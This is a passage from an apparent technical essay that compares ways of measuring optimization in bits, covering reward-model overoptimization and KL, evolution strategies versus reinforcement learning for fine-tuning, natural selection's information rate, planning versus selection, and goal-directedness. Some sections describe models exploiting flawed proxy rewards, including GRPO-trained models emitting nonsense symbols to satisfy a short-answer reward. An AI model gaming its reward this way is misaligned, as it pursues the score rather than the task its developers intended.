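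Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examine how the peak depends on the amount of human feedback. In their mathematical model, answers have independent, normally distributed gold rewards, and a prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

A set of M comparisons includes at most 2M different answers, so it can't guide a choice among more than that. If one answer in 100 is relevant to a given prompt, 600 comparisons justify a KL of about 2.6 nats, equivalent to choosing the best of 34 answers. With 300,000 comparisons, this rises to 8.7 nats, or the best of about 16,000.

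To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M. The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth, because log M alone fit almost as well in the main test, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for the square root.

The same law held for best-of-n and for exponential tilting, which gives the optimal distribution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The experiment approximated this distribution by reweighting 8,192 answers per prompt from the starting model, without training a new one. The result therefore doesn't contradict the 2022 finding, which concerned how much KL a real training run uses.

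The route also matters if developers collect new feedback along the way. Gao and colleagues predicted that dividing a distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold reward by β × d × ln k. Using three stages instead of one would add 1.1βd, and using six would add only another 0.7βd. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrank over repeated rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three.

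### Other distances

KL is one of several ways to measure how far a distribution has moved. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead. This is usually defined as the average of p′(x)/p(x) over the new distribution, minus 1. It has no logarithm, so a large increase in the probability of a rare answer counts for much more than it does in KL. The paper proves that this quantity, unlike KL, determines how well a reward model's accuracy on the starting model's answers carries over to the new model's.

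The choice of distance can reverse a comparison. In the heavy-tailed example, the altered model has a KL of 0.003 nats, far below the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,000. But its chi-squared divergence is about 10 billion, compared with 499 for best-of-1,000. Measured optimization also grows with n at a different rate under each distance. For large n, doubling the number of answers roughly doubles the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n, while KL rises by only 0.7 nats.

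A developer who wants to limit how far the model can exploit errors in the proxy has a reason to prefer chi-squared as a safeguard, but that doesn't make it a better measure of how much optimization has taken place.

### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

Reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n, but it may use less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks with both methods, without a KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had moved the model less and preserved more of its earlier abilities.

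They explain the difference with a small network that has to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit is a correct answer for a picture of an even digit. Supervised training may teach the network to label every even digit "0", which changes many of its answers for no benefit. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and reinforces the correct ones, so a network that already labels a 4 as "4" can keep doing so.

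KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this small network and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation of 0.52, which would account for about 27% of the variation. Both studies used D(p‖p′), the reverse of the direction in the 2022 experiment. KL may therefore be useful, though imperfect, for predicting side effects, which is different from measuring progress toward the objective.

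*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, examines where reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changes a model. It compares the model's probabilities before and after training at each token (a word or piece of a word), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit, so a few extreme values can't dominate the average. One training method left the probabilities almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions, and another, with no KL penalty, did so at more than 83%.

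Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the starting model's answers recovered the improvement, and doing the reverse removed it. This strongly supports the 2022 warning that small, well-chosen changes can have large effects.

When a reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, the KL that success requires can be separated from the rest. If the starting model solves a problem one time in eight, always solving it requires at least log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's score for a correct answer. A model reaches this minimum by giving only correct answers, in their original proportions. If it always gives one solution that the starting model wrote once in a million attempts, the KL is about 20 bits, and the extra 17 bits only reduce variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes growing evidence of this loss of variety in practice.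 Trained models succeed more often on a single attempt, but with many attempts they sometimes solve fewer problems than the starting model.

### Two searches with the same start and objective

Garrabrant's least-disturbance measure, with the direction of the divergence reversed, compares methods more fairly. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and two methods both raise the average by 2. Best-of-27 uses 2.3 nats of KL divergence, and a reinforcement-learning run uses 10. The smallest divergence that would produce that average is 2 nats, so both methods get a score of 2 nats.

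For a fixed starting model and reward, this score always ranks methods in the same order as their average proxy reward, so it adds a unit of measurement without changing the ranking. It also leaves out the computation used by the search. Best-of-27 generates 27 answers to every prompt, while a model trained once with reinforcement learning then generates only one.

Two searches that reach the same proxy reward can differ in true quality. In the 2022 experiment, the two methods had different gold rewards at the same proxy reward, and the method with the higher gold reward early on had the lower peak. Even when two searches share a starting model and a reward model, the true quality of their results depends on which of the many high-scoring answers each search tends to find.

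## Comparing gradient descent with evolution

Gradient descent and natural selection both build up improvements in small steps, but they use very different feedback, so they differ in more than speed. Which one is faster, and by how much, depends on what we count.

### Feedback per step

When a developer trains a network with 4 billion parameters, each gradient step uses 4 billion numbers, one for each parameter. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) uses the standard estimate that running a network forward takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working backward to get the gradient takes about four more. Computing all 4 billion numbers therefore takes only about three times as much computation as evaluating the error once.

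Natural selection has no equivalent of a gradient. Whether an organism with a new mutation survives and how many offspring it leaves depend on all its genes and on luck, and these outcomes don't indicate which gene should change next.

An evolution strategy is an artificial search with similarly sparse feedback. At each step, the program makes N copies of a network, adds random noise to every parameter of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original parameters toward the noise in the copies that did well:

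new parameters = old parameters + α × average of (Z × ε)

Here ε is the noise in one copy, Z is how many standard deviations that copy's score was above the average, and α sets the step size. If the score is the number of correct answers to 200 questions, each copy supplies at most log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits, so a step with 30 copies supplies at most 230 bits.

A gradient can also contain less information about the objective than its number of components suggests. In reinforcement learning, 500 answers marked right or wrong supply at most 500 bits about the task. The rest of the information in the gradient comes from the network itself, because the training program, unlike a black-box search, can calculate how each parameter affects the probability of each answer.

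### The price of working without gradients

Suppose a search adjusts d parameters to minimize their squared distance from a hidden point. The gradient lies along the line to that point, so one gradient step of the right length reaches it. A search without gradients could instead pick a random direction and move to the best point along it, which removes an average of 1/d of the squared distance. Reducing the squared distance a thousandfold this way takes about 6.9 × d moves, which is 690 for 100 parameters and 28 billion for 4 billion parameters.

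General theorems give a similar factor. Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved in 2017 that on convex (bowl-shaped) objectives, a random search of this kind needs at most about d times as many steps as gradient descent. John Duchi and colleagues showed in 2015 that on noisy convex problems, no method that uses only the objective's values can avoid a factor of this order in the worst case.

Reinforcement learning makes the comparison less one-sided, because it estimates its gradient by trying out actions. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 analysis in which the amount of exploration needed grows with the square of the number of parameters if a method explores by changing parameters, and with the fourth power of the delay before a reward if it explores by trying actions. Evolution strategies explore by changing parameters, so long delays favor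 them over reinforcement learning, while a large number of parameters favors reinforcement learning.

Blind search is far worse than either gradient descent or evolution. *Blind Random Search with Noisy Measurements* (Zhou and Spall, 2026) studies a search that draws each candidate without using earlier results. With p parameters, its distance from the best possible score shrinks in proportion to k^(−γ/p) after k candidates, where γ is 2 for a bowl-shaped objective. For such an objective, halving the distance takes 32 times as many candidates with 10 parameters, and about 10^15 times as many with 100.

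Lacking gradients is less of a disadvantage when the objective depends on only a few directions in the parameter space. Noise in the other directions doesn't affect the score, so a network with 4 billion parameters and 100 directions that matter is about as hard to improve as a network with 100 parameters.

Pretrained language models may come close to this. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that searching a low-dimensional set of adjustments can adapt such models as well as searching all the parameters. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites later work in which changing 13 parameters was enough to learn mathematical reasoning tasks. The worst-case factor is therefore a poor guide to fine-tuning, although it may still apply to training a network from scratch.

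### How fast natural selection can gain information

In 1961, the population geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated the speed of natural selection in bits. He counted a gain of log₂(1/p) bits when a gene variant spread from a fraction p of a population to all of it. Without selection, the variant would spread to the whole population by chance with probability p. Kimura's count therefore equals Yudkowsky's score for the variant's spread, with a baseline of no selection.

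Selection spreads a variant by reducing the reproduction of organisms without it. If L is the fraction of reproduction lost to selection in one generation, then in the simplest case the losses add up to ln(1/p) by the time the variant is universal. This gives

bits per generation = L / ln 2

Kimura used a loss of about 0.2 per generation, which gives 0.29 bits. At one generation a year, natural selection would have accumulated around 10^8 bits in a lineage over the 500 million years since the Cambrian.

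David MacKay, a physicist, showed in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) how much sex can change the rate. His model is OneMax with genes. A genome has G sites, and fitness is the number of sites with the good variant. The population doubles each generation, and the better half survives. Without sex, the number of good sites rises by roughly one per generation at best. With sex, if a fraction f of the sites are already good, the gain is

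0.62 × √(G × f × (1 − f))

which is largest when half the sites are good. A population that starts there needs about 2.5 × √G generations to get every site right, as long as it is large enough not to lose good variants by chance.

Sex helps because a child takes each gene at random from one of two parents. Siblings can differ by many good genes at once, so selection has a lot of variation to act on. Without sex, offspring differ from their parent only by new mutations, and once most genes are good, most mutations are harmful.

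It may seem odd that removing half the population, which is one bit of selection, can improve hundreds of genes. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and Maintenance of Information in Evolution*, give a general limit that explains it. They measure information as the KL divergence between the probable genetic states of a population with selection and without it, and prove that

information gained per generation ≤ population size × cost of selection

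If only the better half of the population can reproduce, the choice of parent for each birth differs from a random choice by one bit. With N births, the population can gain up to N bits. This limit holds for any kind of selection, mutation or recombination.

For example, take a genome with a million sites, half of them good at first, in a population of 10,000. Specifying every site takes a million bits:

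| Estimate | Gain per generation | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's rate | 0.29 bits | 3.4 million |
| MacKay, without sex | about 1 good site | about a million |
| MacKay, with sex | up to 310 good sites | about 2,500 |
| Limit of Hledík, Barton and Tkačik | 10,000 bits | at least 100 |

The two populations in MacKay's model lose the same share of their offspring, but one evolves about 400 times as fast as the other. Natural selection therefore has no single speed, even when the objective and the number of deaths are fixed.

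On the 100-bit OneMax problem, a sexual population in MacKay's model needs about 25 generations, while local search needs about 450 steps, or 18 times as many rounds. But if 1,000 parents produce 2,000 offspring each generation, the population tests 50,000 candidates, about 110 times as many as local search.

### Natural evolution as an algorithm

Paixão, Pérez Heredia, Sudholt and Trubenová (2017) applied the methods of runtime analysis to a standard model from population genetics in *Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution*. In this model, mutations are so rare that each one either dies out or takes over the population before the next appears. The search therefore has one current genome, like the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. A mutation that changes fitness by Δ takes over with probability

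(1 − e^(−2βΔ)) / (1 − e^(−2NβΔ))

where N is the population size and β is the strength of selection. Unlike the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, the population usually loses good mutations by chance, and it occasionally keeps harmful ones.

Suppose N is 1,000, β is 0.01, and each correct bit of a 100-bit OneMax string adds 1 to fitness. A good mutation then spreads to the whole population only 2% of the time. If each mutation changes one bit, the population needs about 23,000 mutations to reach the target, compared with 450 queries for local search.

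In a small population, the search may not finish. When one bit is wrong, a random mutation is 99 times as likely to break a correct bit as to fix the wrong one. Helpful mutations must therefore be about 100 times as likely as harmful ones to spread through the whole population, which in this example requires a population of about 230. Paixão and colleagues prove that the running time is close to n log n above a threshold of this kind and exponential below it.

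They also found problems where the biological model does better than the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. It is moderately better at crossing some valleys, where solutions must get worse before they get better. It can also use the size of an improvement, which the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm ignores. However, the model leaves out recombination, which accounts for most of the speed in MacKay's results.

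### The chance of drawing a trained network at random

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, come close to calculating Yudkowsky's score for gradient descent. Their baseline is the distribution of random parameters from which training starts. They estimate the probability that a network drawn from this distribution would behave almost exactly like the trained one, with an average KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats between the two networks' outputs.

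Their method starts at the trained parameters, picks a random direction, and finds how far the parameters can move before the outputs change too much. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the volume of the region where the outputs stay similar. In n dimensions, the volume depends on the nth power of these distances. With 31 million parameters, a direction in which the region extends 1% further than in another adds about 10^134,000 times as much to the estimate.

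A few extremely long directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose use the training program's records of past gradients to sample more often from directions that are likely to be long, then correct for the uneven sampling. The estimates still tend to be too low, by an unknown amount.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. This is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits that computers often use to store one. The figure can be this high if the trained parameters lie far outside the usual starting range, but the volume estimate may instead be much too small.

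The cutoff of 0.01 nats is arbitrary, but raising it tenfold would remove only about 51 million bits, or 4% of the total. This estimate assumes that the volume grows roughly with the cutoff to the power n/2, which holds for small cutoffs.

Yudkowsky's measure would count every network that performs at least as well as this one, not only those that behave like it. Counting the 1,000! equivalent networks produced by reordering 1,000 neurons in a layer lowers the score by only about 8,500 bits. The number of truly different networks that perform as well is unknown, so 1.2 billion is best read as a rough upper limit on Yudkowsky's score.

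A higher bit count also doesn't mean a better network. Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of an image classifier, one with an extra incentive to do badly on a set of held-out images. That version generalized worse, but the region around it was smaller, so it had more bits. It had learned more complicated behavior, and the method measures how specific the behavior is, regardless of its quality.

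The figure for Pythia is about ten times Kimura's estimate for natural selection since the Cambrian. Both results are in bits, but they have different baselines and targets. Kimura counted gene variants that replaced others, while Scherlis and Belrose measured how precisely millions of parameters must be set to reproduce a network's behavior. Few people would conclude from these figures that training a small language model took ten times as much optimization as evolving humans from Cambrian animals.

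### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

Experiments on fine-tuning avoid this problem, because researchers can start two methods from the same network and give them the same reward. The gradient method in most of these experiments is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

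Earlier work with evolution strategies used 10,000 or more copies per step to train networks with a few million parameters. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies to fine-tune seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as using 100, 50, 6 and 3 to make 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

All methods had the same number of sample evaluations. The evolution strategy did best on all seven models, raising accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method. In most cases it matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning with less than 20% of the evaluations.

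In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared the same evolution strategy with a different implementation of GRPO and got the opposite ranking. They tested two small models on four tasks, and GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight cases. Its lead was usually 3 or 4 points, but 22 points on Countdown with a small Llama model.

Three of the research groups tested the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on Countdown:

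| Experiment | Accuracy before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Gan and Isola | 6.7% | 27.5% | 44.2% |
| Abdi and colleagues | not given | 56.4% | 53.0% |

GRPO's accuracy differs by 42 points between experiments, more than the gap between the two methods in any row. Settings and scoring rules clearly have a large effect on the results, so none of these experiments establishes that one method is better in general. The experiments do show that an evolution strategy with 30 copies can fine-tune billions of parameters, which the worst-case theory gave little reason to expect.

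### One experiment in five units

Hoy and colleagues compared the two methods by training a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. They reported enough detail to compare the resources each method used in several ways. The last row below assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, and that the evolution strategy uses only each copy's total score.

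| Per task | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 steps | Evolution strategy, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.2% | 75.7% | 79.3% |
| Steps | 80 | 100 | 300 |
| Answers generated | 40,000 | 600,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Compute, relative to GRPO | 1 | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Information from rewards, at most | 40,000 bits | 23,000 bits | 69,000 bits |

After 100 steps, the evolution strategy is about as accurate as GRPO. It generates 15 times as many answers but uses only 3.7 times the compute, because it doesn't use backpropagation. It also has a lower limit than GRPO on how much information it can get from rewards, because it adds up the results for 200 questions before using them. It may therefore need fewer bits of feedback than GRPO to reach similar accuracy.

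The version with 300 steps is more accurate on every task, but it used 11 times the compute. GRPO's training had leveled off, so running it for longer might not have closed the gap. Nobody tested what a better use of that compute would have achieved.

Which method moved the model further also depends on whether the change is measured in its parameters or its answers. After training on Countdown, the evolution strategy had moved the parameters 87 times as far as GRPO, but the KL divergence of its answers on that task averaged 0.21 nats, versus 0.38 for GRPO.

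Most of the movement in the parameters was a random walk. If no direction affected the reward, the expected squared distance after T steps would be

α² × T × d / N

where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of copies. With the settings in this experiment, the formula predicts a distance of 87 after 100 steps, almost exactly what Hoy and colleagues measured. By another of their formulas, for an objective with a constant slope, at most 8 billionths of the squared movement in a step follows the gradient. This tiny part is enough to learn the task because most of the remaining movement barely affects the reward.

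Training a model on one task can affect its other abilities. Abdi and colleagues found that a model trained on Countdown with the evolution strategy kept getting worse at HellaSwag, a test of common sense, after its Countdown accuracy had stopped rising. The model trained with GRPO stayed stable. Hoy and colleagues found a mixed pattern after training on all four tasks in turn. With the evolution strategy, general knowledge fell by 3.7 points and instruction following rose by 2.2. With GRPO, general knowledge rose by 0.8 points and instruction following fell by 1.3.

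The two methods may also exploit a flawed reward differently. Qiu and colleagues rewarded models for short answers. Models trained using GRPO with little or no KL penalty sometimes produced nonsense symbols, while those trained using the evolution strategy never did, even without a penalty. The evidence is limited because the study used only two training prompts and eight test prompts.

The two methods can also be compared by running time. Separate machines can test the copies in an evolution strategy at the same time, and they need to exchange only scores and the seeds of the random noise. Generating the noise can still be slow. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) speeds this up by using simpler noise. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, full noise takes almost 17 million random numbers, while the simplest version takes 8,192, in two lists that are multiplied together to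 fill the table.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that the simpler noise increases the sampling variance by only 0.098% at this size, if the objective is roughly linear nearby. They also developed a version that scores one copy for each direction of noise instead of two. Given equal running time, it beat the earlier version in 11 of 14 fine-tuning tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. These improvements make evolution strategies faster without changing how many steps they need.

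### Random guesses around a pretrained model

Gan and Isola tried a method that changes a pretrained model in one step rather than many. It makes 5,000 versions of the model by adding random noise, scores each on 200 training questions, and keeps the best 50. These 50 models then answer new questions by majority vote. Gan and Isola aimed to give this method and its competitors equal training compute, but by their own formula PPO had about half as much.

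On Countdown with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, random guessing reached 85% accuracy, compared with 71% for an evolution strategy and about 69% for PPO and GRPO. It also outperformed them on many of the other tests, which covered mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry.

Much of the advantage on Countdown came from voting. When the other methods also voted over 50 answers, they reached about 79%. On a set of school mathematics problems, 19 points of the gain came from correcting the format of answers and 12 from solving more problems. GRPO's gains on the same problems also came partly from formatting.

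The ranking depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Random guessing takes one round of training, while the other methods take hundreds. With 200 processors, a run with 2,000 guesses reached 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes, or almost 11 hours of processor time. After training, 50 models have to answer every question, so the method takes little compute to train but a lot to use. Gan and Isola reduced the compute needed per question by training a single model on the group's answers, which took about 2% more compute. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the school problems fell only from 76.4% to 74.9%.

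Random guessing works here because good models are common near the starting point. On school mathematics, almost none of the random changes to the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) matched or improved its original accuracy, but 64% of those to the largest (32 billion) did. The method didn't improve GPT-2, an older model with 0.1 billion parameters. When the method started from an untrained network, accuracy stayed near zero at every size.

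The best of 5,000 guesses scores 13 bits on average by Yudkowsky's measure, whatever the model. Guessing did not improve GPT-2, but the single best guess alone substantially improved a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, because pretraining by gradient descent had already brought that model to a region full of good solutions.

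## Comparing planning agents with selection processes

An evolution strategy can test thousands of bad networks and lose only computing time. A planner acting in the world often gets no second try, like a general who can consider many plans for a battle but fights it only once.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski argues that the usual notion of an optimizer covers two kinds of process. A *selection* process can produce any candidate in its search space and gets feedback on each one it tries, and only its final choice has to be good. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path through the world. It gets partial feedback from sensors on the way, and each decision affects both the outcome and the options that remain.

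Opening the three-dial lock is selection if the thief can try settings all night, but control if the first wrong setting triggers an alarm.

Demski considers the baseline problem much more serious for control than for selection. In selection, the candidates and the objective are explicit, so an observer can compare the result with a random candidate. A controller takes only one path, so the alternatives are hypothetical. The observer has to decide what would have happened without the controller, and may also have to infer its goal. Demski thinks it may still be possible to invent a measure of "control power". It would give a very low score to a bottle cap, which works without responding to anything, and a high score to a thermostat-like device, even one that does no searching.

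Some cases are hard to classify as selection or control. A gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts can try any of them at any time, as in selection, but each try costs money. Good search algorithms also involve some control, because each query uses time that the algorithm can't get back. Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a process rather than two kinds of process.

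### Searching inside a model

A chess program combines selection and control. Every move counts in the real game, but the program chooses each one by testing many possible moves in a model of the game. According to Demski, putting a search inside a controller is the best way known to make a powerful controller.

Queries are hard to count when a searcher can test options on a copy first. Suppose a thief has an exact copy of a lock with 1,000 settings, including its combination. Trying settings on the copy in random order takes 500.5 tries on average, and the thief then opens the real lock on the first attempt. Black-box complexity counts queries but not the computation between them, so this search takes one query if tries on the copy count as computation. A second thief, who searches on the real lock, needs 500.5 queries on average. If tries on the copy counted as full queries, the first thief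 would score slightly worse than the second, although only the second risks arrest by making repeated attempts on the real lock. How many tries on the copy should count as one real attempt depends on the risk and effort a real attempt involves.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained programs to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. The programs normally chose each move using a search tree of 64 positions. On a board with 81 cells, the first player makes at most 41 moves, so a program can search about 2,600 positions in its model during a game that produces only one actual win or loss.

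The model may also be wrong. If the copy has a 90% chance of sharing the real lock's combination, the thief still finds the copy's combination every time and scores ten bits in the model, but averages nine bits on the real lock. Further tries on the copy can't raise that average. Demski compares confusing the two scores to confusing a map with the territory.

### What an observation is worth

A controller depends on what it observes, so we might try to measure its power by the information it receives. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit of this kind. They measure control by how far it reduces the entropy of a system, meaning the uncertainty about its state in bits:

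entropy reduction with feedback ≤ largest reduction without feedback + I(X; C)

Here X is the system's starting state, C is the controller's action, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between them.

Suppose a thief knows the combination, but the three dials are at random positions and the room is dark. Turning the dials by any number of clicks leaves their positions as random as before, so without feedback the thief cannot reduce their entropy. If a flashlight shows one dial, the thief gains 3.3 bits of information and can set that dial correctly, which reduces the entropy by 3.3 bits. A thief who sees all three dials can reduce it by about ten bits.

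If each dial has a stop at 0, the thief can turn it back to the stop and count forward in the dark. The entropy again falls by ten bits, but without any observation. The first term in the bound covers reductions like this one, which the system's mechanism makes possible.

We can see why the bound holds by considering each action separately. When the controller chooses a particular action, it does the same thing as a controller that always takes that action without looking, so in those cases it can't reduce the entropy by more than the first term. Knowing the action also reduces our uncertainty about the starting state, by I(X; C) bits on average. Combining the cases can only add uncertainty, so the bound still holds.

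The bound does not depend on goals. A thief who reliably sets the dials to the wrong combination reduces the entropy as much as one who opens the lock.

John Wentworth similarly asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can add. He proposed giving an agent a random goal and measuring how many bits an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. He conjectured that observing n bits could add at most n bits of optimization.

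The conjecture turned out to be false. One counterexample is a device that stores a million random bits and lets anyone with a 50-bit password overwrite them. An agent that has to guess the password controls about a billionth of a bit on average, while one that knows the password controls a million bits. Observing even a single bit can add hundreds of bits of control. In a second counterexample, an agent can write a 1,000-bit number, but a device erases the number unless its last bit matches a hidden one. The agent controls about 500 bits on average without knowing the hidden bit, and 999 if it knows.

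This is compatible with Touchette and Lloyd's bound because the bound's first term is the largest reduction a blind controller could achieve from *any* starting distribution. If the password is certain to have a particular value, a blind controller that always enters that value can set all million stored bits, so the bound allows a reduction of 1,000,050 bits for a controller that learns the password. A blind controller achieves almost nothing when every password is equally likely, but the bound doesn't compare the two controllers from the same starting distribution.

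The number of bits an agent observes is therefore a poor guide to how much it can change. The password is useful only to someone who knows what it opens, and somebody had to build the device. How many of the million bits we should credit to the person who enters it depends on whether we take that knowledge and the device as given.

### Credit for Deep Blue

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky raises a similar problem with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers designed Deep Blue once, but the machine had to search for good moves again in every game.

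Suppose each win by a game-playing program scores 100 bits compared with random play. Scores on independent problems add up, so ten wins score 1,000 bits and 10,000 wins score a million. If the program is a million bits long, its design can't score more than a million bits, because a random string of that length has at least a 1 in 2^1,000,000 chance of being that program. Beyond 10,000 wins, the program's total is higher than any score its programmers could have earned for designing it, even though the program hasn't improved.

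Adding the programmers' score to the machine's would count the same wins twice. The programmers get the credit if the baseline is a world without the program, and the machine's search gets it if the baseline is the same machine playing random moves. Yudkowsky notes that when people can see an obvious program for solving many problems, the solutions together impress them no more than the program does. One commenter objected that, by this reasoning, playing checkers would require no more optimization than water needs to run downhill, since a program can now play checkers perfectly. Another replied that a known solution may still have taken optimization to produce.

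The same problem arises when evolution produces an animal that plans. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having two levels. A slow outer process, driven by real consequences such as death or bankruptcy, trains and constrains an inner process that learns faster but may pursue the wrong thing.

Bits of optimization from planning agents and from natural selection are hard to compare. Kimura estimated that natural selection has accumulated about 10^8 bits in a lineage since the Cambrian. Someone who correctly chooses between two equally likely options every ten seconds of waking life would accumulate as many in about 48 years. But that person chooses with a brain that natural selection produced, so those bits can be counted toward either the person's total or natural selection's.

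Training can also move credit from one level to the other. Jones's Hex programs used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network suggests moves, a tree search improves on them, and the network then trains on the improved play. As the network learns, it starts to suggest moves that previously required a search. The search then contributes fewer bits relative to the network's first suggestion, even though the whole program plays better.

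### Trading training for search at run time

It is hard to divide credit between training and run-time search, but experimenters can measure how much search a given amount of training replaces. On the 81-cell Hex board, Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold cut in search compute, until the search was down to a single position. This surprised Jones, who had expected run-time search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement. His explanation is that a run-time search has to find a good answer for only one case, while training has to improve performance on all of them.

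Whether longer training or more search uses less compute overall depends on how often someone uses the program. Suppose training takes a million units of compute and search takes 15 units per game, and that training ten times as long would cut the search to one unit per game. The longer training would use less compute in total after about 640,000 games.

*Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives a general formula. If multiplying training compute by 10^β lets a developer divide run-time compute by 10^α at the same performance, total compute is lowest when a fraction α/(α + β) of it goes to training. With Jones's trade-off between training and run-time compute, this fraction is 54%.

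In language models, extra inference has substituted for training at a similar rate. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as many. The ratio of inference compute may be lower, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and use less compute per token. If model size grew with the square root of training compute, a common rule, the ratio would be between four and five.

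The rate looks very different for reinforcement learning on AIME, a mathematics competition. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, also from Epoch AI, discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's reading of published charts. In his reading, multiplying run-time compute by 100 raised scores from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying reinforcement-learning compute by 100 raised them only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to cover the same range from 20% to 80%, and Epoch AI's formula would assign reinforcement learning only a third of the total. The evidence is weak, since the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis.

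Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, treat model size, training data and the number of attempts as one allocation problem. The cost of an attempt is proportional to the model's size, so a budget that gives a model with 70 billion parameters one attempt gives a model with 7 billion ten. If each attempt by the smaller model succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

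1 − (1 − p)^10

If p is 20% on every problem, ten attempts are expected to solve 89% of the problems. But if p is 40% on half the problems and zero on the rest, ten attempts solve only about half, even though the average p is still 20%. The value of repeated attempts therefore depends on how difficulty is distributed across problems, as well as on the model's average accuracy.

Roberts and colleagues studied 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters and concluded that a model meant for repeated attempts should be much smaller than usual and train on far more text. They then trained such models, which outperformed conventionally sized ones with the same total compute. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, which assumes that someone can recognize the correct answer.

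In practice, a reward model may have to choose among the candidates. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that generating more candidates is better than more training when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

Run-time compute also takes several forms. A model can extend one line of reasoning, generate several complete answers and vote on them, or search among partial solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that these methods differ in the resources they need and in how they fail, so treating them as one budget makes studies hard to compare.

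### Evidence of a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* offers a way to score a controller without knowing whether it searches or who designed it. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is the extent to which a goal helps to predict what the controller does. For a single decision, the predicted probability of each action is proportional to e^(k × expected utility), where k represents how reliably the agent pursues the goal. The score is

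MEG = highest value, over all k, of the average of log₂(predicted probability of the action taken × number of possible actions)

If the goal doesn't help, the best prediction is that all actions are equally likely, and the score is zero.

The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best k then predicts an 80% chance of moving toward the cheese, and the score is

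0.8 × log₂(0.8 × 2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 × 2) = 0.28 bits

The paper gives this as 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit. The table compares MEG with the average of Yudkowsky's measure, using a mouse that moves at random as the baseline:

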